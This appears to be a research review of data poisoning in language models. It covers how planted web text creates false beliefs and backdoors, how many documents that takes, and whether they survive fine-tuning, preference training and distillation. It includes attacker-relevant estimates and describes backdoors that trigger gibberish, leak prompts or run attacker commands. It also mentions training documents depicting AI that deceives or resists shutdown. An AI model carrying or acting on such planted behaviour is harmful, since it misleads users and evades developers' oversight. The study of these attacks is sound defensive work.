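# Persistence of Planted Pretraining Beliefs Through Post-Training and Distillation

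## How training could plant a false belief and pass it on

A language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train it on trillions of tokens, most of them from public web pages that no one has checked by hand. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can supply a little of the training text. Data poisoning means supplying training text in order to change how the finished model behaves.

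Data poisoning can plant a belief in a model. A planted belief is a false claim or slanted preference that the model favours because someone added documents asserting it to the training data. It can bias the model's answers to anyone who asks about the subject. Researchers study how such beliefs are planted, whether later training removes them, and whether they spread to other models.

We will use an invented example throughout. Two companies, Brand A and Brand B, make printers, and Brand B's break down less often. Someone with a stake in Brand A wants future chatbots to tell people that Brand A's printers break down less often.

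### From a web page to a student model

The attacker starts by posting reviews, forum answers and comments under news articles, all stating that Brand A printers are more reliable than Brand B printers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for such a post to enter a model's training data. The page has to accept text from strangers, the post has to appear in the plain text that a web crawler extracts, and the page has to pass the developer's filters for language and quality. The attacker has little or no direct control over these conditions, and so posts widely.

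In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. When a planted page reads "the more reliable printers come from Brand A", the adjustment makes "A" more probable after the words before it. Nothing in the procedure marks the sentence as false, so only other text, such as honest reviews, can lower that probability.

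The planted pages are a tiny part of the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete recent pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, which uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more selective "midtraining" text, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. Developers also return to trained models and run the same next-token training on newer documents. This continual pretraining gives an attacker a second chance to plant pages.

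A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers show the model example prompts with the responses it should imitate. SFT adjusts the model much as pretraining does, but uses only its predictions of the response tokens. A response that correctly compares the two printer brands trains the model against the planted claim, but if no response mentions printers, any change in the model's belief is a side effect of training on other subjects.

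Preference training follows. Each example holds two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, trains directly on these pairs and uses the model from before this stage as its reference point. If whoever marks a pair of answers about printers doesn't know that Brand B is more reliable, they may prefer the false answer for its style. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million SFT examples and 150 thousand preference pairs, spread over chat, instruction following, mathematics and other subjects. Ettinger and colleagues add a round of reinforcement learning, largely on problems whose answers a program can check, which probably don't include questions about printer reliability.

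If the printer claim has survived to this stage, the model that holds it is now an assistant, and assistants write much of the text that developers use to train other models. For one part of Olmo 3's long-document training, Ettinger and colleagues used OLMo 2 Instruct, the previous generation's assistant, to write all the exercises. The infection rate is the share of generated training examples that contain the planted content. A model that firmly favours Brand A may still have an infection rate of zero for the printer claim if it writes only algebra problems.

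Distillation means deliberately training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. In text distillation, the student trains only on the responses the teacher writes. In logit distillation, the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the most likely tokens at each position. For example, if the teacher is about to name a brand and gives "A" a probability of 0.7 and "B" 0.3, a single written answer gives the student one of the two names, while logit distillation gives it both probabilities. The student can later serve as a teacher itself.

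### Backdoors, beliefs and doses

Much of the research on poisoned training data concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a set trigger phrase. For example, a model might answer normally until the prompt contains a certain string of characters, and then produce gibberish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three backdoors and one attack without a trigger, which they call belief manipulation.

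Backdoors and planted beliefs are hard to find for different reasons. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the tester does not know the trigger. Anyone who asks the right question can find a planted belief, but a tester who has no reason to suspect printers will not ask about them. An odd string of characters also hardly occurs elsewhere in the training data, so little contradicts what the attacker attaches to it, whereas the printer claim competes with everything else people have written about the two brands. Results about backdoors therefore give only indirect guidance about beliefs.

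Triggerless attacks also differ in what they plant. Zhang and colleagues planted 50 false facts, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest, and 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson printers. Unlike a false fact, a planted preference may have no correct answer to restore, and Zhang and colleagues chose the favoured product at random. The invented printer claim counts as a false fact only because the example sets the breakdown rates; "Brand A is nicer to use" would be a preference.

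Chaudhari and colleagues planted behaviours, which need not be claims. In one of their examples, a model summarises a customer's complaint about a glass product and, without any trigger phrase, adds a recommendation for an invented shop called Gibble. The natural measure is how often the recommendation appears, since there is no pair of true and false answers to compare.

Studies report the size of an attack in two ways. The poisoning rate is the share of training tokens or examples that the attacker supplied. The dose is the number of planted documents or statements that the model sees. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) calculate both in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens, so a dose of 250 documents comes to 420,000 tokens. The same dose is 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million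 parameters (adjustable weights) but 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, because the larger model trains on far more text.

Rates from different studies should be compared with care because they are shares of different things. Zhang and colleagues mostly use 0.1% of pretraining tokens, which would mean a billion planted tokens in every trillion. For Chaudhari and colleagues, 0.25% means 25 examples in an instruction-tuning set. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) uses rates as high as 100%, but its continual-pretraining text consists only of statements about the facts under test, so a 50% rate there is a very different exposure from 50% of web text.

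### Belief as a preference between two answers

The word "belief" here makes no claim about a mind. Churina and colleagues define it as a learned preference between competing factual alternatives, and they read it off the probabilities that the model assigns. Put the question to the model, find the probability of the false answer and of the true answer, and compare their logarithms:

$$\log p(\text{false answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{question})$$

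A positive value means that the false answer is the likelier of the two. (Churina and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so in their figures a positive value favours the truth.)

Suppose two models are asked, "Which printers are more reliable, Brand A's or Brand B's?" The first, trained on clean data, gives "Brand A" a probability of 0.02 and "Brand B" 0.05. The measure, using natural logarithms, is −0.92. The second, trained on the same data plus the planted pages, gives "Brand A" 0.06 and "Brand B" 0.03, so the measure is +0.69. The difference between the models is 1.61, which corresponds to a fivefold change in the odds of A against B. Without the clean model for comparison, a positive value could come from a mistake in the ordinary web text or a tendency to name the first brand in the question. The strictest comparison is with a matched control, a model trained identically except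 that the false statements are corrected or removed.

A positive value does not mean that the model will give the false answer. In the example, the two answers together have only 9% of the probability. The rest belongs to other replies, and if "It depends on the model" has 40%, users will see that reply most often. Rescaling the two answers to sum to one gives "Brand A" 67%, but *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) cautions that such a score measures relative preference between two fixed candidates, not probability over all possible answers.

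Wording can also distort the comparison. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, point out that different phrasings of the same answer divide its probability among them. If the poisoned model also gives 0.05 to "B's machines", the true answer has 0.08 in total, more than the false answer's 0.06, but the measure is still positive. Churina and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each further token can only lower the total, so answers of different lengths are not quite comparable, although the paper says they are. *Recompute or Reuse?* uses the average per token to reduce this advantage of short answers. For single-word answers, the sum and the average are the same.

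Another way around the problem is to compare whole sentences that differ only in the order of the names. Zhang and colleagues compare "HP makes more ink-efficient printers than Epson" with the same sentence after swapping the brands, and Graf and colleagues use the same method. Both count how often the model prefers the planted version. This count is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the preference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

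A model's free-form answers provide a separate measurement. Churina and colleagues sort these answers into correct, poisoned and ambiguous. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) treats free generation and the scoring of fixed strings as two of five ways to determine a model's choice, and warns that the choice can change with the method. A claim that a belief "survived" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measurement was used.

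### Why persistence matters

Bad advice about printers does modest harm to an ordinary user. The harm is greater when other safeguards rely on information stored in the model's weights.

Many systems look up documents before they answer (retrieval-augmented generation). An attacker can plant false documents in the collection they search, and several defences use the model's memory to catch them. *GuardRAG* (2026) lists such methods as a separate group. In one of them, *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model writes passages from memory, compares them with the retrieved ones and settles on the most reliable account. Wang and colleagues describe this memory as "reflecting the consensus from extensive pre-training and instruction-tuning data". Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use almost the same words and add that the model can use this memory to rebut malicious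 documents.

An attacker who wrote part of the training data has altered that consensus. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that shows what could follow. In one of its three checks, a model answers the question without seeing any documents, then summarises what each retrieved document claims. The system drops documents that strongly contradict the model's own answer without evidence of a legitimate update. Suppose the model holds the printer belief and answers "Brand A" from memory. If a retrieved test report finds that Brand B's printers break down less often, the check may discard the report as suspect. The damage is limited because the check keeps any document the model is unsure about, and by default it runs only when the other two checks disagree. The defence assumes that the model's memory is sound, and Munir and colleagues state that poisoned training data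 is outside the threat they address.

Using one model to check another similarly depends on their errors being independent. If two reviewers each miss an error one time in ten, and their misses are independent, both miss it one time in a hundred. But if both learned that Brand A is more reliable, the second reviewer adds almost nothing on that question, even though its agreement looks like confirmation. A shared prior is a planted belief that several models hold because their training has a common source. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that panels of model judges treat agreement as a sign of correctness, though models can agree because of shared bias. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models reviewing each other's work, repeats a warning from earlier research that the errors of highly capable models are strongly correlated.

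### Four separate questions

The printer story, from the first fake review to the panel of agreeing models, involves four questions that need separate answers: whether the belief forms in pretraining, whether it survives post-training, whether it transfers to a student model, and whether models that look independent end up sharing it.

Multiplying the estimates for each step is valid only if each estimate is conditional on the steps before it. Graf and colleagues meet this condition for the steps from web page to training set. For example, they estimate the chance that a page passes the filters given that the comment was on it and the crawler captured it. Such estimates are rarely available for the longer chain. Zhang and colleagues plant their claims in pretraining and follow them through SFT and DPO, so their results bear on whether a planted belief survives post-training. Chaudhari and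 colleagues plant theirs later, during the teacher's instruction tuning, whereas a belief from the web would first have to survive pretraining on all the other data. Their work can show what a student learns from a teacher that already has the behaviour, but not whether a false web page would have produced such a teacher.

A belief can also survive in the teacher but have no obvious route to the student, if the teacher never writes about printers. Two developers who have never used each other's models can still end up with models that share the belief, if both collected the same planted pages.

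## How false documents become a belief during pretraining

A false web page can give a model a belief only if the page enters the training data and training on it outweighs training on everything else relevant to the subject.

### From comment section to training data

Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted under a web page ends up in pretraining data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of the three conditions for entry described earlier. They measured each probability on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets.

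Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. To avoid harming live sites, the researchers replaced the comments in archived copies with planted question-and-answer pairs, which averaged 37.5 words. The planted text survived extraction on 71.9% of these pages. The filters then removed most of what remained: 28.8% of pages passed the rules on length, repetition and symbols, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, which leaves 5.5%. The estimate is therefore

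$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about one page in 750. To get 250 comments into the data, an attacker would have to visit about 186,000 pages, but would post on only about 6,300 of them, since the rest have no comment section. The real number of visits is probably higher. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted them without an account.

None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. A comment asserting that gravity does not exist in Australia passed them all. Having a language model revise planted comments over several rounds did not significantly raise the share that passed. Ordinary comments passed at a similar rate (7.2%), so whether a comment passes seems to depend mostly on the page around it.

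Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but that text doesn't get into the data because browsers load advertisements separately from the page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on planted pages. The claim that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, whereas a backdoor's trigger phrase survived in 6.7% and strings of random characters in 1.2%. A paraphrase keeps a sentence's meaning, which is enough to plant a belief, but it often changes the exact characters that a backdoor depends on.

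### How many documents it takes

The clearest evidence about how many planted documents are needed comes from backdoor experiments. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in each model's training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and the researchers tested whether the model produced gibberish after the trigger. Models of every size did so with 250 documents, but not with 100. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest models as in the smallest, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

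A second backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, gave the same pattern. The researchers resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many planted samples the model had trained on, rather than on the rate. The required number varies, however. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which also planted gibberish and language switching, found that a model's sensitivity to poisoning changed with its size and with how far its training had progressed.

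The printer claim, unlike a backdoor, has to compete with honest text, and this could change the dose it needs. Suppose that *m* planted pages complete the sentence "The more reliable printers come from Brand ..." with "A", and *n* honest pages complete it with "B". If the model gives "A" a probability of *p* and "B" the rest, the training loss from these pages is

$$-m \log p - n \log (1-p)$$

which is lowest at *p* = *m*/(*m* + *n*). A model that fits this text perfectly therefore reproduces the proportions in it. With no honest pages, the best *p* is 1 however large the training data is, and the planted pages only have to be numerous enough for the model to learn the pattern. With 250 planted pages and 50 honest ones, *p* is 0.83. If the developer collects ten times as much web text and so picks up 500 honest pages, *p* falls to 0.33. By this reasoning, the dose for a contested claim has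 to grow with the training data. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model also generalises from pages that word the claim differently.

Graf and colleagues partly tested this by pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, of which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% was planted text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text repeated 40 short exchanges many times. On 20 new comparisons, models trained without the planted text favoured the planted side 52–55% of the time. Planting raised that figure by between 3 and 21 percentage points, and it worked about as well when the exchanges read like ordinary prose, without labels such as "User" and "Assistant".

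Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the dose follows from the poisoning rate. Four of the runs form two pairs with almost the same dose but a tenfold difference in rate:

| Model size (parameters) | Poisoning rate | Dose (tokens) | Rise in preference for the planted side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
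| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The effect tracks the amount of planted text much more closely than its share of the training data, as it does for backdoors. But the models also differ in size, and a larger model may learn enough extra from each example to make up for the dilution, so the question is not settled. Models trained without the planted text had almost no preference between the rivals, so the rest of the web text cannot have favoured either side strongly, and there was little contrary text to outweigh. The effect also levelled off. With 52 million planted tokens, the largest model still preferred the side that the planted text did not favour in more than a quarter of comparisons.

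The number of pages an attacker would have to try depends greatly on whether dose or rate matters. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so the 260,000 tokens in the first row come to about 5,200 comments. On the HalfLife estimate, the attacker would have to try about 4 million pages. If the attacker instead needs 0.001% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens, that is 59 million tokens, or 1.2 million comments, and the attacker would have to try nearly 900 million pages. Graf and colleagues use a target of 250 pages as their illustration, which makes the attack look easier than either figure does. They take that target from Souly and colleagues, whose planted documents were more than 30 times as long as a comment.

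### Competition with true text

Medical misinformation is a harder case for the attacker, because a large medical literature contradicts it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested it by inserting AI-generated articles into The Pile, a public training dataset that includes text from the medical database PubMed. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation (about 2,000 articles) increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the increase was in responses to adversarial prompts and that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

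So a rate of 0.001% had a modest effect even with PubMed in the same dataset. The measure covers harmful medical content in general and doesn't count the individual false claims that the model came to favour. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's output against biomedical knowledge graphs, which are structured databases of medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

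Training might favour the truth even when true and false statements are equally common. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model assigned to the correct solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have written. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data scores 50%.

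The 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0% against random errors, a slight preference for the truth, while smaller models showed none. No model preferred the correct solution against the consistent false rule. Scores there ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, and most of the shortfall below 50% was due to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The results depend heavily on the measure used. The same 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons with the one error that appeared in the data, but much of that lead existed only because the model had spread its remaining probability over many different errors.

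An attacker's pages resemble the consistent rule because they all make the same claim, whereas honest mistakes about printers vary. Consistency alone does not explain the results, though. A different false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution, lost ground to the correct answer (55.6% for the truth at the largest size), and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. Arithmetic also has regularities that a model can learn and apply to new problems, but a model cannot work out a printer brand's breakdown rate from its name.

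A model could also reduce its training loss by learning which texts are unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that false statements cluster, so that one false statement in a document makes the next more likely to be false. In a set of annotated news articles, pairs of events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are a rough proxy for false claims. If the hypothesis is right, a comment may be a good place to plant a false belief, because a single false comment under an accurate article gives little sign that the text is unreliable.

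The most direct test of competition would mix true and false statements about the same fact in known proportions. Churina and colleagues may seem to have done this. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 facts, written in styles from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% and 100% it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7-billion-parameter model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, which does not match its results.)

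These ratios are shares of the small 52-fact corpus, not of web text. For comparison, 10% of Olmo 3's pretraining data would be 590 billion tokens. The paper also doesn't make clear what a ratio means for any one fact. At 50%, every fact might appear equally often in true and false versions, or half the facts might appear only in the false version.

The results fit the second reading well. If training on nothing but false statements flips about 60% of facts, then poisoning a tenth of the facts should flip 6% of them and poisoning half should flip 30%, and both figures fall within the observed ranges. The paper also reports some "poisoned questions" at the 10% ratio, even though the average is mostly clean. If this reading is correct, no fact had both true and false statements about it in the new data. The experiment would then show how readily false statements displace an answer from the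 original pretraining when the new data does not contradict them.

A model's preference stayed stable over long stretches of training and then changed abruptly. In the condition with only false statements, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or about 77 statements per fact at four examples per step.

Churina and colleagues also looked for the change inside the network, using a technique called the logit lens, which turns the model's internal state after each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the shift towards the false answers was concentrated in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network, though individual facts varied. On the question of which animal runs fastest, the provisional answer stayed with the cheetah until layer 26 and then moved to the tiger. On another question, it had already changed by layer 9. Copying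 internal states from the clean model into the poisoned one restored up to 56.8% of the correct preferences, and copying them in the late layers worked best. This helps to locate the change, but it does not prove that the poisoned model still stored the correct answers, because the clean model supplied them.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued training existing models on text that included false sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared the results with matched controls. When the text also included true statements alongside the false ones, a Qwen model still began its answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts. The number of false statements also mattered. In the main comparison, with 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. With 500, two of the smaller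 models still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports far weaker results for Qwen3-8B trained on documents asserting 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but using 500 raised it only to 32%. Differences in the facts, documents and tests may account for much of the gap between the two studies.

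### Forgetting and timing

Pretraining is long, so most planted pages come well before its end, and later training can weaken their effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) measured this in *Train Once, Answer All* by pretraining a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, with benchmark questions and their correct answers scattered through the text. Overfitting, the extra accuracy from having trained on the test questions, was about 1 percentage point for questions that appeared 4 times and 19 points for those that appeared 144 times. Because the leaked answers were true, the experiment shows how far repetition offsets forgetting but not how a false answer competes with a true one.

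An earlier study by Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found that a model can forget even 144 repetitions if its training data exceeds five times the Chinchilla amount, a guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount and kept its 19 points. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Bordt and Pawelczyk spread the copies evenly through the run, so some came near the end. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues concluded that large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten data from the beginning of training.

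Another experiment in the same run also suggests that timing matters. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint noise patterns to some of the training text and found that the influence of patterns from late in training was easier to detect in the model. An attacker who posts comments online cannot choose when a model will train on them. But midtraining and continual pretraining come late, so a planted page in one of those stages probably has more influence than the same page in the main run.

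Even an uncontested claim can be hard to instil. Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted facts about invented entities, which no other text could contradict. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured how probable the model found these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the data. The experiment used 26 million tokens, and by the end the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

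Backdoors also fade, though slowly. After the language-switching backdoor reached almost 100% success, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data alone for at least another 1,700 steps. The success rate then fell at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the planted samples into the earlier data. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the early decline did not reliably predict how long the backdoor would last.

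For planted facts, the subject of the later text may matter more than its amount. After 2,048 further training updates on text that left out the countries with false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu's Qwen model gave the false answers on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on true statements about the same countries suppressed the false answers. This suggests that honest reviews of printers would weaken the printer belief much faster than the same amount of text about other subjects. The result is consistent with the forgetting of leaked test questions, because 2,048 updates is short compared with a full pretraining run.

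A model can also forget one detail of a claim but retain the rest. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts saying that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. When asked for the number of charges, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training, but in only 3 later on. Yet 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires still asserted arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Fewer than half of those 15 gave the figure of 183. The models had learned the story from the posts' wording, separately from the number. In a follow-up experiment, passages that gave the correct figure of 24 but described "arrests for arson"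 still produced the false claim in 58.3% of responses.

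## What survives supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a planted belief affects them only if it survives SFT and preference training. Few experiments have followed a planted claim through both stages. The most direct is by Zhang and colleagues, who planted false facts and product preferences in pretraining data and then tested for them in the post-trained models.

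### One hundred planted claims

The researchers used the code for OLMo, an earlier series of open models from the Allen Institute, to train models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted text at random positions. For SFT, they trained the models to be helpful on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and to be safe on the preferred responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of response pairs. They then applied DPO with the same two datasets.

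The planted claims covered 100 pairs of rivals, 50 from the product preferences and 50 from the false facts described earlier (for example, that a hippopotamus is heavier than an elephant). GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, with one answer favouring each side. For each pair, the researchers put 40 questions into the planted text with the answer they wanted and kept the other 10 for testing.

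The ten test questions measure slightly different things for products and facts. Questions about two car makers or printer brands cover several qualities, such as reliability and ink efficiency, so a model passes the test by favouring the brand in general. Questions about a fact mostly reword the same comparison, such as whether Newton or Feynman made his discoveries earlier, so they test whether the model still asserts a single false claim when the wording changes.

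The researchers counted how often the planted answer was more probable than the alternative, in both poisoned models and unpoisoned models that had gone through the same post-training. The poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often after both SFT and DPO, for products as well as facts.

The paper shows the size of this increase only in bar charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points, so the increase was probably no larger than that. If an unpoisoned model favours HP over Epson in 50 of 100 comparisons, a 25-point increase would raise this to 75. The planted claims thus shifted many answers but left many others unchanged.

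The paper also prints a few written answers. In one reply to a user, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote after SFT and DPO that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave false areas for both states as support (Texas is much larger). This shows that the planted claim could appear in an assistant's own words, but not how often it did.

It is also unclear how much of the effect post-training removed. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after post-training. They give only examples of the effect before post-training, such as a pretrained model recommending HP over Epson for high-volume printing. A 15-point increase after post-training could therefore be the whole effect of pretraining or the remainder of a much larger one.

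### Three backdoors and a misread threshold

The same study tested three backdoors, each in separately trained models whose pretraining data contained 0.1% planted text. One made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger. After SFT and DPO, poisoned models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and without it they wrote as fluently as unpoisoned models. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose a company's private instructions. In all but the smallest model, this backdoor revealed more of the prompt than a handwritten request did in an unpoisoned model.

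The remaining backdoor, a jailbreak meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. In a preprint from October 2024, Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety fine-tuning had overwritten it. They withdrew this explanation in the version published at ICLR in 2025, reporting that the models had never reliably learned the behaviour, even before safety training. With so little planted text, the models could not produce coherent replies to harmful requests. Likewise, when a planted belief is missing from a finished assistant, the model may never have acquired it in pretraining.

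The much lower poisoning rate often cited from Zhang and colleagues, 0.001%, applies only to the gibberish backdoor. Because this was their most potent attack, they tested it at 0.1%, 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of the training tokens, and it clearly survived post-training at 0.001% and above. They tested beliefs only at 0.1%, so the experiment does not give a minimum rate for beliefs.

### The dose for each claim

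The 0.1% was split across many claims, so the dose for each was much smaller. The paper doesn't state explicitly whether products and facts shared a training run, but its list of models suggests that they did. It describes 105 saved models, from seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages. Four of the settings are for the gibberish backdoor, one per poisoning rate, and the other two backdoors have one each, which leaves one for beliefs.

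If all 100 pairs shared one run equally, the dose for each was

$$\frac{0.001 \times 100 \text{ billion tokens}}{100 \text{ pairs}} = 1 \text{ million tokens}$$

Each pair had 40 planted questions, which leaves 25,000 tokens per question. A short question and answer are perhaps 50 tokens with their formatting, so each exchange would have appeared about 500 times in training.

One million tokens is 0.001% of the training data, which happens to be the rate at which the gibberish backdoor survived. So although people wrongly apply that figure to beliefs, it may be about right for a single claim. But the experiment planted 50 false facts together, and they could have reinforced one another. For instance, a model might learn that comparison questions in this kind of text tend to get false answers.

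An attacker who posts comments of about 50 tokens would need 20,000 of them in the training data to reach one million tokens. Graf and colleagues estimate that one page in 750 yields a usable comment, so the attacker would have to try about 15 million pages. Zhang and colleagues instead consider Wikipedia, citing earlier work that estimated an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition just before the site exports its text. Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of OLMo's training data, so the attacker could alter just under 0.3% of the total. Reaching 0.1% of the total would require filling more than a third of that alterable text with planted claims. A single claim at 0.001% would need less than half a percent of it.

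### How far the result extends

The models Zhang and colleagues tested were weaker than the assistants people use. They trained them on about 5% of OLMo's full dataset, and their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, against 63% for the fully trained OLMo model of that size. It scored 25% on one set of difficult science questions, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Better-trained models might resist false facts more strongly because they have more knowledge that contradicts them. This matters less for product preferences, which often have no correct answer.

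Post-training was also light. Neither dataset was chosen to correct the planted claims, so the experiment tested only whether a belief survives training on other subjects.

The planted documents were chats between a user and an assistant, whereas an attacker's web pages would mostly be ordinary prose. The chats copied the formats of five existing assistants, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, and none matched the format the researchers used in post-training. Even so, thousands of chats in which an assistant praises HP train the model directly on the behavior that the test measures.

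A newer experiment suggests that the chat format is not necessary. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with the earlier study, planted a backdoor in models with up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor made a software agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Some planted documents acted out the behaviour in chats, while others described it in ordinary prose like that of technical notes. After post-training, the prose worked at least as well as the chats in every combination of model size and trigger, and usually much better.

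Hu and colleagues also added a final round of reinforcement learning and measured the backdoor after each stage. With prose documents and an ordinary-looking trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of test prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate had been low before SFT, which brought out the planted behaviour by teaching the model the chat format. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the rate after reinforcement learning was only 10.5%. A contested claim about printers might survive post-training less well than this backdoor.

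Another limit is that scoring prepared answers can miss false claims that models make when they write their own. Tian and Rizoiu checked the scores against written answers in their study of false capitals. In three model families, some written answers asserted the false capital even though the true one had scored higher, but no model wrote the true capital when the false one had scored higher.

A model can state a false claim without consistently using it. Tian and Rizoiu also tested their eight models with a guessing game. The models answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the capital from their answers. The models almost always preferred the false capital in direct comparisons, but the rule picked it in only 2.7–21.3% of games. This was still 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training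 on true statements. An assistant that prefers the answer "Brand A" might therefore still give mostly sound advice when a decision depends on the claim indirectly.

Other researchers have checked only parts of the experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated the backdoors, but no one appears to have published a replication of the belief result from pretraining through DPO. The closest recent studies plant false facts in models that are already trained. Half of the eight models in Tian and Rizoiu's main comparison had already been instruction-tuned before they were trained on the false statements, so they could not be used to test whether the statements survive that tuning. In a follow-up, Tian and Rizoiu mixed false statements with SFT on a general instruction dataset, but they measured only the effect on a broad knowledge test.

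### Heavier post-training and expectations about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a test with far more post-training. For some models, the planted documents portrayed AI systems acting well in difficult situations. For others, they portrayed misaligned systems, which deceived people, sought power or avoided being shut down. The test then measured how the finished assistants chose to behave.

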